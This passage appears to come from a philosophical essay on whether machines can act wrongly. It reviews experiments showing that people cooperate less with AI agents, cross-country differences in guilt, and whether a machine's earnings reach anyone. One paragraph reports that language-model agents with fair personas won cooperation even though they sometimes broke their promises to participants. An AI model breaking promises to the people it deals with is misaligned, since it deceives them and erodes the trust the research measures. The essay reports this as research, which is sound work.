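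In another game, the AI agent first took a risk that could benefit the participant but earn the agent nothing extra. Only 22% of participants returned the favour, compared with 43% when the partner was a person. Those who took advantage of the AI agent also reported much less guilt than those who took advantage of a person.

The AI agent was simpler than Tit for Tat. It cooperated with a fixed probability, equal to the share of people who had cooperated in the same role. Participants heard only that developers were designing it to be sensitive to the results of its decisions, much as people are. They treated it worse than human players, even though it would cooperate just as often on average. Karpus and colleagues also describe earlier research on repeated games in which programs won people's cooperation as long as the people thought they were playing against another person, but cooperation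 collapsed when they knew it was a machine.

Karpus and colleagues suggest that we see a person's cooperation as a sacrifice, made after weighing selfish interests against shared ones. A machine seems only to have followed its programming, so we don't feel we owe it anything. This explanation resembles the philosophers' objection that a program's author has already settled what it does. It is a reasonable guess, but these experiments didn't test it against other explanations.

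The difference may also depend on where people live. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games with 600 participants in Japan and compared them with the original participants, who lived in the United States. These are the percentages who cooperated:

| | US, with a person | US, with AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with AI |
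|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust game, second player** | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited a cooperative partner rated their guilt at 1.5 on average if the partner was a person and 0.7 if it was an AI agent. Participants in Japan rated their guilt at 2.5 on average for exploiting an AI agent, about the same as for exploiting a person.

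This doesn't show that people in Japan treat machines and people alike. The study by Karpus and colleagues had only a 23% chance of detecting a real difference of the size they observed across the two games. They have better evidence that the difference is smaller in Japan than in the United States, though only in the Trust game. They can't say why, but their participants in Japan may have been more willing to believe that machines have feelings, more concerned about their own reputations, or more likely to imagine a person behind the machine.

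The Japanese data are from the summer of 2021 and the American data are older, so neither group had used anything like today's language models. Attitudes may well have changed since then.

### Whether anybody loses

When a participant takes all the points from a machine, usually no person loses money. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed the instructions from more than 160 studies of how people cooperate with machines. They found that some researchers paid the machine's earnings to a person and others paid them to nobody, and that not all of them told participants which.

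In an experiment with 1,198 participants, people reciprocated substantially more toward a machine when they knew that a person would receive its earnings than when they knew that nobody would. The partner was a machine in both cases, so its lack of intentions can't explain the difference. At least some of people's apparent refusal to give machines credit is therefore indifference to a loss that harms nobody.

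This may not be the whole explanation. In their follow-up experiments, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI agent was earning money for the institution it represented, and participants still exploited it in the Trust game. But people may care less about an institution than about a particular person.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by having a person receive the partner's earnings in every condition. The partner's moves could come from that person, from a program whose code the participant can read, or from dice. If participants treated the program like the dice, that would suggest they care about intention. If they treated it more like the person, they would be judging something the dice lack, such as how the program responds to the participant's moves.

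A later experiment with language models shows that people don't always cooperate less with machines. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly but not when acting selfishly or altruistically* describes the experiment, in which 1,152 participants played games that let players talk first. The researchers gave the models selfish, cooperative or fair personas. Only the fair models got people to cooperate about as much as they do with one another, even though these models, like the human players, sometimes broke their promises.

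The participants therefore weren't simply rewarding the partner that was kindest to them. A partner that cooperates whatever happens is easy to exploit. Talking with the models may have led some participants to believe that the models had intentions, or it may just have made the models easier to predict. The cooperation rates fit both explanations.

### From how people judge to how they should

Even if people always judged unintended harm less harshly, they might be wrong to do so. The Americans in these experiments felt less guilty about exploiting a machine than the Japanese did. If people's ordinary judgments determined what is wrong, exploiting a machine would be worse in Tokyo than in New York. Some relativists would accept this, but everyone else needs a reason to prefer one group's judgments to the other's.

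The claim that "wrong" can't apply to unintended conduct is about what the word means, so evidence about how competent speakers use it could count against the claim. Decisions about money provide little such evidence, because a woman who accepts $1 from a computer may think the offer was wrong and still want the dollar. Martin and Cushman deliberately avoided moral language, describing rewards and punishments to participants as additions and subtractions. A more direct test would be to show people a program's moves and code, then ask whether the program did anything wrong and whether they blame the program, its author or nobody.

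If the purpose of blame and punishment is to change behaviour, they can work on anything that learns, including a Q-learning program. Retaliating against Tit for Tat can't improve its rule, although complaining to Rapoport might have led him to submit a different program.

If we judge others morally in order to choose good partners, we need to predict how they will behave. Martin and Cushman think this is why their Responders paid so much attention to the choice of die, and the envelope game gives a similar reason for caring about motives. But we rely on people's intentions partly because we can't read their minds as we read code. Anyone who has read Tit for Tat's code knows how it will treat them and would learn nothing more by asking what it intends.

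When Responders could switch to someone else, 52% of Rollers chose the fair die, compared with 18% when Responders could add or subtract money. This wasn't a fair test of whether the threat of leaving works better than the threat of punishment, because the additions and subtractions took effect only one time in twelve. Even the difference between the largest reward and the largest penalty was worth only about 33 cents on average, while choosing the selfish die earned a Roller an extra 67 cents.

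People use blame to change each other's behaviour and to choose partners, but they usually also expect an answer from the person they blame. A Q-learning program that changes its estimates hasn't given one. People who think the expectation of an answer is essential to blame will say that we can train or avoid such a program, but not blame it.

Explanations of where our judgements come from can weaken both sides' appeals to ordinary practice. If people punish bad luck because a useful impulse misfires, their punishment of an unlucky Roller is no evidence that the Roller deserves it. Likewise, if people care about intentions because intentions help predict behaviour, their concern is no evidence that intention matters in itself. A critic who excludes Tit for Tat from moral judgement only because we normally consider intentions would then have a weak case. A Kantian would have less to worry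 about, because Kant based his view of moral worth on an argument about what makes a will good, not on how most people judge.
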